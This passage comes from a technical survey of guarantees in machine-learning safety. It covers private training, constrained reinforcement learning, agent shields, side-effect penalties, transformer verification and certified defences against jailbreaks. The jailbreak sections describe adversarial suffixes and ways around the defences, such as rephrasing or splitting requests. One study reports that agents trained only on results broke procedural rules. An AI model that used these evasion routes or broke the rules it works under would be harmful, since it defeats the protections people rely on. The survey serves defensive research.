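The guarantee covers one record at a time, and whoever trains the model decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and one person may have written many documents. The guarantee is weaker for a group of related records, because ε for k records can be up to k times as large. The VaultGemma data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For a short document with seven copies, ε could therefore be as high as 14 instead of 2, which raises the allowed change in probability from a factor of 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

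According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that appears in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a whole where it is clear which data belongs to whom.

Results from memorisation tests are consistent with the guarantee so far. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

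The stated budgets can also leave out some privacy loss. De and colleagues, like Tramèr and Boneh, tried many training settings on the same private data and did not count the privacy loss from those trials.

### The objection to public pretraining

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and fine-tuning does not remove them. Sinha and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and others, warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security". Li and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 fine-tuning work that scraped text may contain personal information, and advised selecting public datasets more carefully for real use.

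Despite this objection, the stated guarantee still holds in full for the fine-tuning records, such as patient notes that a hospital uses to fine-tune a public model. But the objection changes what the best accuracy figures mean. The 86.7% on ImageNet relied on four billion labelled pictures from an internal company dataset, which got no protection. Tramèr and Boneh's results also depended on public data from a similar domain, and many medical tasks may have little such data.

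Choosing the public data well can improve private training. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* describes a method that uses part of the privacy budget to find the best mix of public sources. On mathematical web pages at ε = 1, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% compared with an even mix.

*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a June 2026 talk on fine-tuning Gemma models, limits its privacy claim to protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction. This is narrower than claiming that the whole model is private, and DP-SGD can provide this protection regardless of what the pretrained model has memorised.

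## Training agents under safety constraints

The methods discussed so far mostly concern networks that handle one input at a time. An agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to earn more. An agent trained this way may cause harm that does not affect its reward. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting the average amount of harm, blocking dangerous actions, and penalising changes to the agent's surroundings. Each approach needs different information in advance, and supplying that information has often been harder than applying the approach to a larger network.

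### Limiting the average cost

In the first approach, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a dangerous area. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most a limit d. The usual way to do this is to maximise

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and to adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as training goes on:

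λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while the agent is above the limit and falls while the agent is below it. The number α sets how fast λ changes.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut, which earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 60, or a detour, which earns 6 at a cost of 10. The cost limit is 25 and the step size α is 0.001. When the penalty weight λ is 0, the robot takes the shortcut, which exceeds the limit by 35, so λ rises to 0.035. Two more shortcuts raise it to 0.105. The shortcut is now worth 10 − 0.105 × 35 = 6.3 and the detour 6 + 0.105 × 15 = 7.6, so the robot switches to the detour. Each detour then lowers λ by 0.015, and after two of them the shortcut is the better choice again.

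In the long run this robot takes the shortcut on 30% of its trips, and its average cost is exactly 25. That average meets the limit, even though the cost of every shortcut is more than twice the limit. The example also shows why a policy may break the limit repeatedly during training.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. Their algorithm, CPO, computes a new multiplier at every update and restricts how far the policy can move in one step. They proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

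d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the policy change, γ is the discount factor for future costs, and ε is the largest change, across all situations, in expected future cost from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε.

In practice CPO did much better than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The largest policy network had roughly 9,000 parameters. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the ordinary multiplier often over- or under-corrected. Fixed penalties were very hard to set. With a weight of 1, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn reward.

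Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a harder common test, with 18 constrained environments whose layout changes in every episode. Three kinds of robot have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching fragile or dangerous objects. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and compared CPO with the ordinary multiplier, added to two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. In the table, excess cost measures unsafe steps above the limit, and unconstrained PPO scores 1 on both measures. Doggo is the four-legged robot.

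| Method | Reward, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Reward, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The simple multiplier came close to meeting the limit and CPO did not, which reversed the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO. But the agents that met the limit lost most of their reward, and on Doggo they achieved almost nothing. Doggo learned to walk when trained without the constraint, so the difficulty was learning to walk while avoiding hazards.

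The ranking also depends on the task. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) reports tests on simulated robots that had to keep to a speed limit. For one robot with a cost limit of 152, the average cost was 150 with CPO, 152 with PPO plus a multiplier, and 165 with TRPO plus a multiplier.

Even a training run that meets the limit throughout involves many unsafe steps. The Doggo runs lasted 100 million steps, so 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would add up to 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues point out that agents trained with standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. This is tolerable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

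The method needs a cost signal for every harm that matters. In Safety Gym, the simulator provides one by detecting contact with an object. For most real tasks, nobody can write a function to compute one, and critics say that constraints just move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function, like a reward function, can be learned from human judgements, and that it may carry over better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

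### The multiplier on language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, learned both functions from human judgements and applied the multiplier to Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one judgement. Dai and colleagues had people rank answers separately for each quality and mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They used the harmlessness data to train a cost model that gives harmful answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

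They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning could not readily enforce that, so they required the average cost plus an adjustable margin, d, to be at most zero. Nine answers at −2 and one harmful answer at +8 have an average cost of −1, so this set would meet the constraint with d = 0 but fail it with d = 2.

After three rounds of training, human raters marked 2.45% of answers as harmful, down from 53.08%. Human raters and GPT-4 also both judged the answers more helpful. The multiplier was not the only cause, because from the second round researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. In a separate, more direct test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the multiplier on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

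The cost signal was much less reliable than a simulator's. The cost models for the second and third rounds correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and pairs of raters agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time. The tests did not cover conversations longer than a single question and answer.

The Lagrange multiplier has scaled, by the definition used here. It was first used on networks with thousands of parameters and later on one with seven billion, and it still holds an average cost near a limit, without a proof that it will do so. Safe RLHF did not include CPO's bound on each update.

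Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the constraint or simplify the training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even its average constraint, and replaces that constraint with one that holds with a stated probability. Such a guarantee still depends on the learned cost function, so if the function misses a kind of harm, the model can meet the constraint and still cause it.

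*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which had been so hard to tune in the earlier experiments. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. That paper also describes SafeDPO (2025), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

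When language models act as agents, software can sometimes check the rules directly, without a learned cost model. *RLVP* (2026) penalises steps that break rules such as checking a precondition before acting, or not repeating a request that has just been refused. Agents rewarded only for results learned to do simple administration and customer-service tasks but broke these rules. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, a four-billion-parameter model took about one-sixth as many harmful actions with the penalty as without it. However, it rarely completed the tasks in either case, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents.

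### Blocking unsafe actions

Unlike a cost limit, which tolerates some violations, a shield is meant to prevent all of them. The shield is a program that sits between the agent and its environment and blocks any action that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) built shields from a simplified model of the environment and a list of safety rules written in a formal logic. It combined the two into a game in which the environment may do anything the model permits, and the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. A program finds every position from which the agent can keep from ever losing, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the agent in those positions.

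One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. If the agent opened it at 94 litres, 6 more litres could flow in and fill the tank before the agent could close it, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank holding only 3. The game for this problem has 602 states.

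A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or override an unsafe choice. Overriding works even on an agent that has finished training. The shield needs no information about how the agent makes its choices, so it works the same way on a large network as on a small one, whereas Katz and colleagues had to reason about the units inside the aircraft networks. The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the blocked actions.

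Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on robots in grids of 9 × 9 and 15 × 9 squares, a simulated car that had to avoid walls, and the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The shields whose construction times were reported, which were all but Seaquest's, each took about two seconds or less to build. No shielded agent broke its rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones, and most of them learned faster.

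A shield requires a model of everything its rules depend on, and the number of states in that model can grow quickly. One robot on a 9 × 9 grid has 81 positions. With one other moving object there are 6,561 combinations, and with ten others there are about 10²¹. A designer can keep the model small by leaving out anything that does not affect the rules. The Seaquest agent learned from full screen images, but its shield tracked only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up. That was enough to enforce two rules about when to surface, but the shield did not protect the submarine from the objects it had to dodge.

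The proof also holds only if the environment behaves as the model describes. If the water tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, but 9 more could then flow in and cause an overflow.

Seaquest was the most complex of the 2017 environments, but the method has been extended to other kinds of problems. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites versions for several agents, for agents that see only part of their surroundings, and for rules that hold with a stated probability. These extensions do not by themselves show that the environments have become much larger.

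Similar guards are now in use around language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Like a shield, both check calls from outside the model. But a designer cannot write a complete model of the internet or of a company's computers, so nobody can compute in advance which harmless-looking calls could lead to trouble many steps later. Even basic information about a tool may be unreliable. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory.

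Shielding has partly scaled to larger models. Similar guards now control language models, and the size of these models is no obstacle. However, the guards lack the original method's proof that no permitted action can lead to a violation later.

### Penalising side effects

A designer who cannot list every possible harm could instead tell the agent to change as little as possible beyond what its task requires, but "as little as possible" is hard to define. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and colleagues, gave an early definition, which penalises the agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Pushing a box across a room brings a small penalty, because the agent can push it back. Wedging the box in a corner brings a larger one, because the agent can no longer reach any situation where the box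 is elsewhere.

The first tests of such penalties used gridworlds, which are small board-like environments. The best-known set, AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017), has levels with only dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. A straightforward version of the reachability penalty needs a value for every pair of states, or 2,500 values for 50 states and about 10¹⁸ for a billion states.

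Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, reduces this burden by tracking a few arbitrary goals instead of every state. For each of these auxiliary goals, the agent learns how well it could still do after a given action. It then receives

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here R is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and Qᵢ is the value the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i. Suppose an action earns 1 point but cuts the value of the only auxiliary goal from 8 to 3. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, so the action is still worth taking, but with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2.5 and the agent does better by standing still.

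In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns lie nearby, but they do not affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the final green cells with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

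Agents trained only for reward did a lot of damage. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as they stopped wandering, and then stopped falling. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped somewhat on static boards, but a large penalty made the agents stop acting. On boards where new cells appear at random, the penalty also counted changes the agent had not caused, and agents tried to destroy the source of the new cells.

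Comparing an agent's actions with inaction at each step has problems too. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car. If the baseline is what would happen were the agent to stop acting now, the least disruptive choice may be to let go of the wheel.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP from gridworlds to SafeLife, which has billions of states. AUP needed only one auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from random exploration without information about the green cells. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

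| SafeLife task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, random new cells | 39% | 111% |

These are large reductions for a method that does not specify what to protect, but much damage remained. On two of the static tasks, agents trained with the simple starting-state penalty did even less damage but earned less reward. Turner and colleagues measured these results on the same eight boards per set that the agents had trained on. In an experiment with more boards, side effects generally rose but stayed below those of agents without the penalty. Too large a penalty again made the agent stop moving.

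AUP requires a sensible baseline, an action that counts as doing nothing, and accurate estimates for the auxiliary goals, but not a list of harms. The estimates become harder to learn as the environment grows. Turner and colleagues found that more complex auxiliary goals were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife to train a separate safety agent meant to work across tasks, and tests it on new boards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty with a step-by-step inaction baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to AUP for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

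Of the three labels, "stalled" fits side-effect penalties best, but only provisionally. Tests of the penalties went from environments with dozens of states to environments with billions in about two years. The only evidence of a stall is that there has been no established result on a much larger environment since. Nobody has shown that the penalties fail at larger sizes, and the 2026 work suggests that researchers have not given up on them.

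## Guarantees for language models

Certificates for image classifiers depend on a measure of distance between inputs and a short list of possible answers. Guarantees for language models need substitutes for both. There is no obvious way to define a small change to a prompt. Software can check an agent's tool call against a written rule, but most of a language model's output is text, and nobody has specified exactly which texts are harmful. How useful a guarantee is depends largely on the choice of substitutes.

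### What counts as a small change to a text

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding, in a table. These numbers can change by small amounts, so researchers can reuse the image methods to prove that the model's answer stays the same when each embedding moves by at most ε. But only the embeddings in the table belong to real tokens, so nearly every other point within that distance corresponds to no text. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the guarantee covers only the original text. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of mismatch the embedding gap.

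Working with the text itself avoids the gap, but there are too many possible texts to try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every permitted input. A practical proof therefore has to use the model's internal structure or restrict the permitted changes.

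Methods usually reduce a long answer to a single label. Some methods look only at the next token, while others pass the whole answer to an oracle, meaning a program or person that marks it as harmful or harmless. The properties proved so far fall roughly into three groups.

| Property | What may vary | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | A few words or characters, or the embeddings | Rewording of the whole text |
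| A harmful prompt is still refused | Tokens added to the prompt | The same request in different words |
| Harmful answers are rare | The model's random choice of words | Every other prompt |

### Bounds on attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended bound propagation to attention. Each token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers computed from its embedding. Attention multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. An operation called softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

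weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Both steps are hard to bound. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1. The method of Shi and colleagues bounds their product from above with a flat plane, qk ≤ q − k + 1. This bound is exact at q = −1 and k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1 and the bound is 3. The opposite plane, qk ≤ k − q + 1, has the same problem with the two points swapped. A layer with 512 hidden units processing 20 tokens computes about 200,000 such products for its scores, and errors in bounding them carry over into the next layer.

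Using the lower of the two planes at every point would be tighter, but the result has a fold, and the number of pieces would multiply from layer to layer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that a ReLU can express this fold, which let them tune a slope for each product, as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. The largest radius they could verify was about the same as with the 2020 bounds on a one-layer sentiment classifier, but up to 3.6 times as large on a six-layer one. Their largest models had six layers, and only one word's embedding could vary. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also tune their bounds and find that the advantage grows with depth.

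Softmax leads to loose bounds because its weights depend on one another. Suppose a verifier bounds one token's weight between 0.45 and 0.7, a second's between 0.25 and 0.5, and a third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.35 and cannot exceed the first.

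Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the exact worst case for softmax given only a separate range for each score, so no method that starts from the same ranges can give a tighter bound. Suppose attention averages two tokens with values 0 and 1, and each score lies between −1 and 1. The average is lowest, at 0.12, when the token with value 0 has score 1 and the other has score −1. In general, every score is at one end of its range in the worst case, and a program needs to check only *n* + 1 combinations for *n* tokens.

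Even this bound was not enough for long inputs. In a synthetic test, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. The strongest attacks found still left the correct answer ahead on average at every length, so many of the uncertified cases were probably robust. Changing one word moves many scores together, but the verifier loses this information when it gives each score its own range. Further progress has to come from tracking how the scores move together, since softmax itself is already solved exactly.

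Zonotopes keep some of the information that interval arithmetic loses about how values depend on each other. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so x − x comes out as exactly 0. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes to certify robustness radii 28 times larger than the previous best. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies them to synonym substitutions, to check toxicity detectors and test for gender bias.

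### From sentiment classifiers to GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended a more elaborate kind of zonotope to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They believe they are the first to report end-to-end verification of a transformer of this size. Carrying the sets through the network layer by layer takes too much computation, so they replace the lower layers with a linear approximation around the original input and add a term for its error.

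Because of that error term, the result falls short of the proof that exact verifiers and interval bounds provide. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that provably bounds the error, but for the reported results they estimate the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. On a small four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the provable bound. They also searched 450 combinations of input and radius for counterexamples and found none, which is good evidence for the result.

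The radius, 0.001 to 0.002, is also only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the certified region contains no other prompt. On the next larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the method certified an attention pattern in 41.1% of cases, although attacks failed to change it in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

Covering real word changes would require a larger region, and GPT-2 may not be stable enough for a proof to exist. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token 21% of the time. This is not necessarily a mistake for a model that predicts text, because different wording can call for a different next word. Stability is a more sensible requirement for a toxicity detector, which should classify both versions the same way.

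Synonym regions also leave out many ordinary edits. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that bounds on embeddings cover substitutions but not insertions, deletions or swaps, which move words to new positions.

Long inputs are a further problem, because most verifiers take longer as the text grows and an attacker can often add a lot of text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) avoids this for state-space models, which read text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory. If each step keeps only a fraction of the old memory, the effect of earlier changes fades, and a formula gives limits that hold however many times a perturbed passage is repeated. On one task, small models trained with these limits kept most of their certificates and more than 80% clean accuracy. With Mamba, a better-known state-space model,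 clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. In attention, the effect of earlier changes doesn't fade in the same way, because a token can draw directly on any earlier one.

Bound propagation for text has stalled, as this report defines the term. After six years, the strict proofs still apply only to small classifiers, and the results on GPT-2 rely on a sampled error term. The methods have improved considerably, but mostly by certifying larger radii on models of similar size.

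### Votes over altered prompts

Randomized smoothing can be applied to models that use attention, but words need a different kind of noise from pixels. One simple option is to hide most of the words at random, classify the text that remains, and repeat.

Suppose a text has 100 words and each run sees a random 10 of them. If an attacker has replaced three words, the chance that a run sees none of the replacements is

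(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 73%

The attacker can therefore affect at most about 27% of the runs. With two possible labels, a label that wins more than 77% of the votes on the original text is certain to win on the altered text. Replacing ten words would let the attacker affect 67% of the runs, and even a unanimous vote could not be certified. Showing more words per run makes the classifier more accurate but gives each replaced word more influence. Lowering the noise has a similar tradeoff for images.

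In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use synonym substitutions instead. A language model can misread a randomly altered text, which wastes votes, so they group the altered versions by meaning and discard those whose meaning has changed too much. They report larger certified bounds than earlier methods, with less computation. They also test the method as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training.

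The best-known defence of this type for character edits is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. Many jailbreaks found by automated search contain strings of odd characters that stop working after a few changes. The guarantee depends on this fragility, so it does not apply to a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences that still makes sense with a few typing errors.

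Models that also accept images are closer to the original setting, because Gaussian noise can still be added to pixels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* uses an oracle to turn each generated answer into a label, such as harmful or harmless, or one of a robot's possible commands. The method then takes the most common label across the noisy runs. The theory still applies when the oracle makes mistakes, provided that its error rate has a known upper limit. That limit is easy to establish for a fixed list of robot commands but not for harmfulness, because careful human raters often disagree about what is harmful.

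### Refusing despite added tokens

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a defence against automated attacks that append a meaningless-looking string to a harmful request. The program erases the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen number. It sends every version, including the full prompt, to a safety filter and refuses the request if the filter flags any of them.

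The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 versions is the original request. If the filter recognises the original, the program refuses the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If up to three added tokens may be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the program has to check 166,751 versions. Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors on different versions were independent, checking 21 versions would block 19% of harmless requests. The real figure should be lower, because the versions of a prompt are nearly identical and the filter will tend to classify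 them the same way.

Kumar and colleagues used both Llama 2, a language model with billions of parameters, and a much smaller classifier as the filter. The proof does not depend on the size of the chatbot behind the filter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that this kind of guarantee covers a wrapper around the model, not the worst-case behaviour of the transformer. Votes and filters have partly scaled, since they work with very large models but guarantee less than a proof about the model itself would.

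### The probability of a harmful answer

A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so a prompt that has produced a thousand harmless answers can still produce a harmful one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that one fixed prompt leads to an answer an oracle marks as harmful.

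The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. If n independent answers include no harmful ones, then with 99% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.005^(1/n)

If 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.53%. With 100,000 harmless answers, the bound falls to about 0.0053%, which would still allow about 53 harmful answers if users sent that prompt a million times.

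Sampling gives no useful lower bound until a harmful answer turns up, which may take millions of attempts. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers instead. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless example answers, find the direction in which the two differ, and use it to steer the search. They then calculate the probability that the unmodified model produces what they found. If a harmful opening consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.3, the model produces it 0.3% of the time, so p is at least 0.003. Each further opening that does not overlap with the others adds its own probability to this lower bound.

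This lower bound is exact, apart from any error by the oracle, however well the steering works. A poor search finds fewer harmful answers, which makes the bound lower but still valid. The method also avoids the problem of network size, because the number of possible answers depends on the vocabulary and answer length, not the parameter count.

The lower bound on a model's probability of giving a harmful answer has the stronger proof. The upper bound, which is needed to argue that the model is safe, is only statistical. Both bounds apply to a single prompt.

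The calculation also assumes that once an opening is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. This is reasonable for instructions that could hurt someone as soon as they appear, but an answer might state a dangerous falsehood in order to correct it in the next sentence. An oracle that judges only complete answers would avoid the problem, but the search would take much longer.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

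Proofs about a trained network might be shorter if researchers understood the computation inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer that computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but lists of 20 would require about 10³⁶ runs. The network finds the largest number by attending mostly to it and copying it to the output. A proof can therefore group the lists, for example by the largest number, the last number (whose query determines the attention scores) and one competing number. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations, however long the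 lists are.

Grouping makes the result less precise. The proof has to assume the worst case for each group, so it counts some lists the network gets right as possible failures. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

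The main obstacle was noise in the weights, the small parts of them that no explanation accounts for. In practice the effects of this noise mostly cancel out, but a short proof can't include a check of how they combine, so it has to cover the case in which they all favor the wrong answer. These worst-case errors then add up from one part of the network to the next. Interval bounds have the same weakness, and a larger network has more parts in which it can occur.

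Explanations of real language models are less exact than the one for this toy network. Researchers often study a model through a replacement network, which imitates one of its layers using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far such imitations of GPT-2's layers can differ from the originals when words are replaced with synonyms. The gaps were large, and usually larger in later layers. Retraining one imitation with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced its largest provable error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to remain among the top 20.

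The verifier could check only one layer at a time, because it does not scale to the whole model. Joining the layers into a single proof requires each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the region already checked for the next layer. At layer 6, the checked region was about a fifth of the required size.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a published explanation of GPT-2. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, as detectors of repeated names. The method proved that one head would keep attending to the same token under a very small change to the embeddings in all 60 test sentences. For the other head, it could prove this in only one sentence. A compact proof that relied on both heads working as described would fail for most of these sentences. Compact proofs are still limited to toy models, though few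 people have worked on them and the idea is only about two years old.

### Whether small-change guarantees protect anyone

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers rarely have a reason to make only small changes to an input. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write a new message instead of adjusting an old one. They asked researchers to choose the permitted changes based on what a particular attacker wants and is able to do.

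Mangal and colleagues argue that certifying such guarantees is still worthwhile because resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. If an attacker can defeat a system with changes nobody would notice, its resistance to larger ones hardly matters. They add that a certificate ends the cycle of new attacks and defences within its radius, and that training for robustness may have other benefits.

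The minimum-requirement argument holds for pictures but not for embeddings. A user can upload a picture with slightly altered pixels to a vision-language model, so the requirement corresponds to a real attack. An ordinary user cannot submit an embedding that lies 5% of the way to the nearest other token. Someone who can feed embeddings directly into the model usually has its weights as well, and could retrain it to be harmful. The GPT-2 certificates therefore do not rule out any attack that an ordinary user could carry out, although they may still be useful for testing explanations of how the model works.

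Erase-and-check holds up better, because attackers do append strings to harmful requests and the proof covers every string up to the chosen length. Gilmer and colleagues' objection still applies, because an attacker blocked from adding tokens can rephrase the request, translate it or spread it over several messages, and the proof covers none of these. The defence is worth having if these alternatives take more effort than the simple, automated attack it stops. Capable language models can now do the rephrasing, so the difference may be small.

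The bounds on harmful answers avoid the objection by leaving out the attacker. They measure how reliably a model handles a given prompt, which is useful for a company that sends the same instruction millions of times. They are less useful for a public chatbot, where the main concern is prompts that nobody has tested.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) that a certificate does not show whether the input is genuine. An attacker's altered picture can have a certificate too, and the user can't tell that certificate from one for an untouched picture. The same is true of a reworded request that gets past a toxicity detector. They also worry that people will take "certified" to mean "secure", and ask for clearer statements of what each scheme covers.

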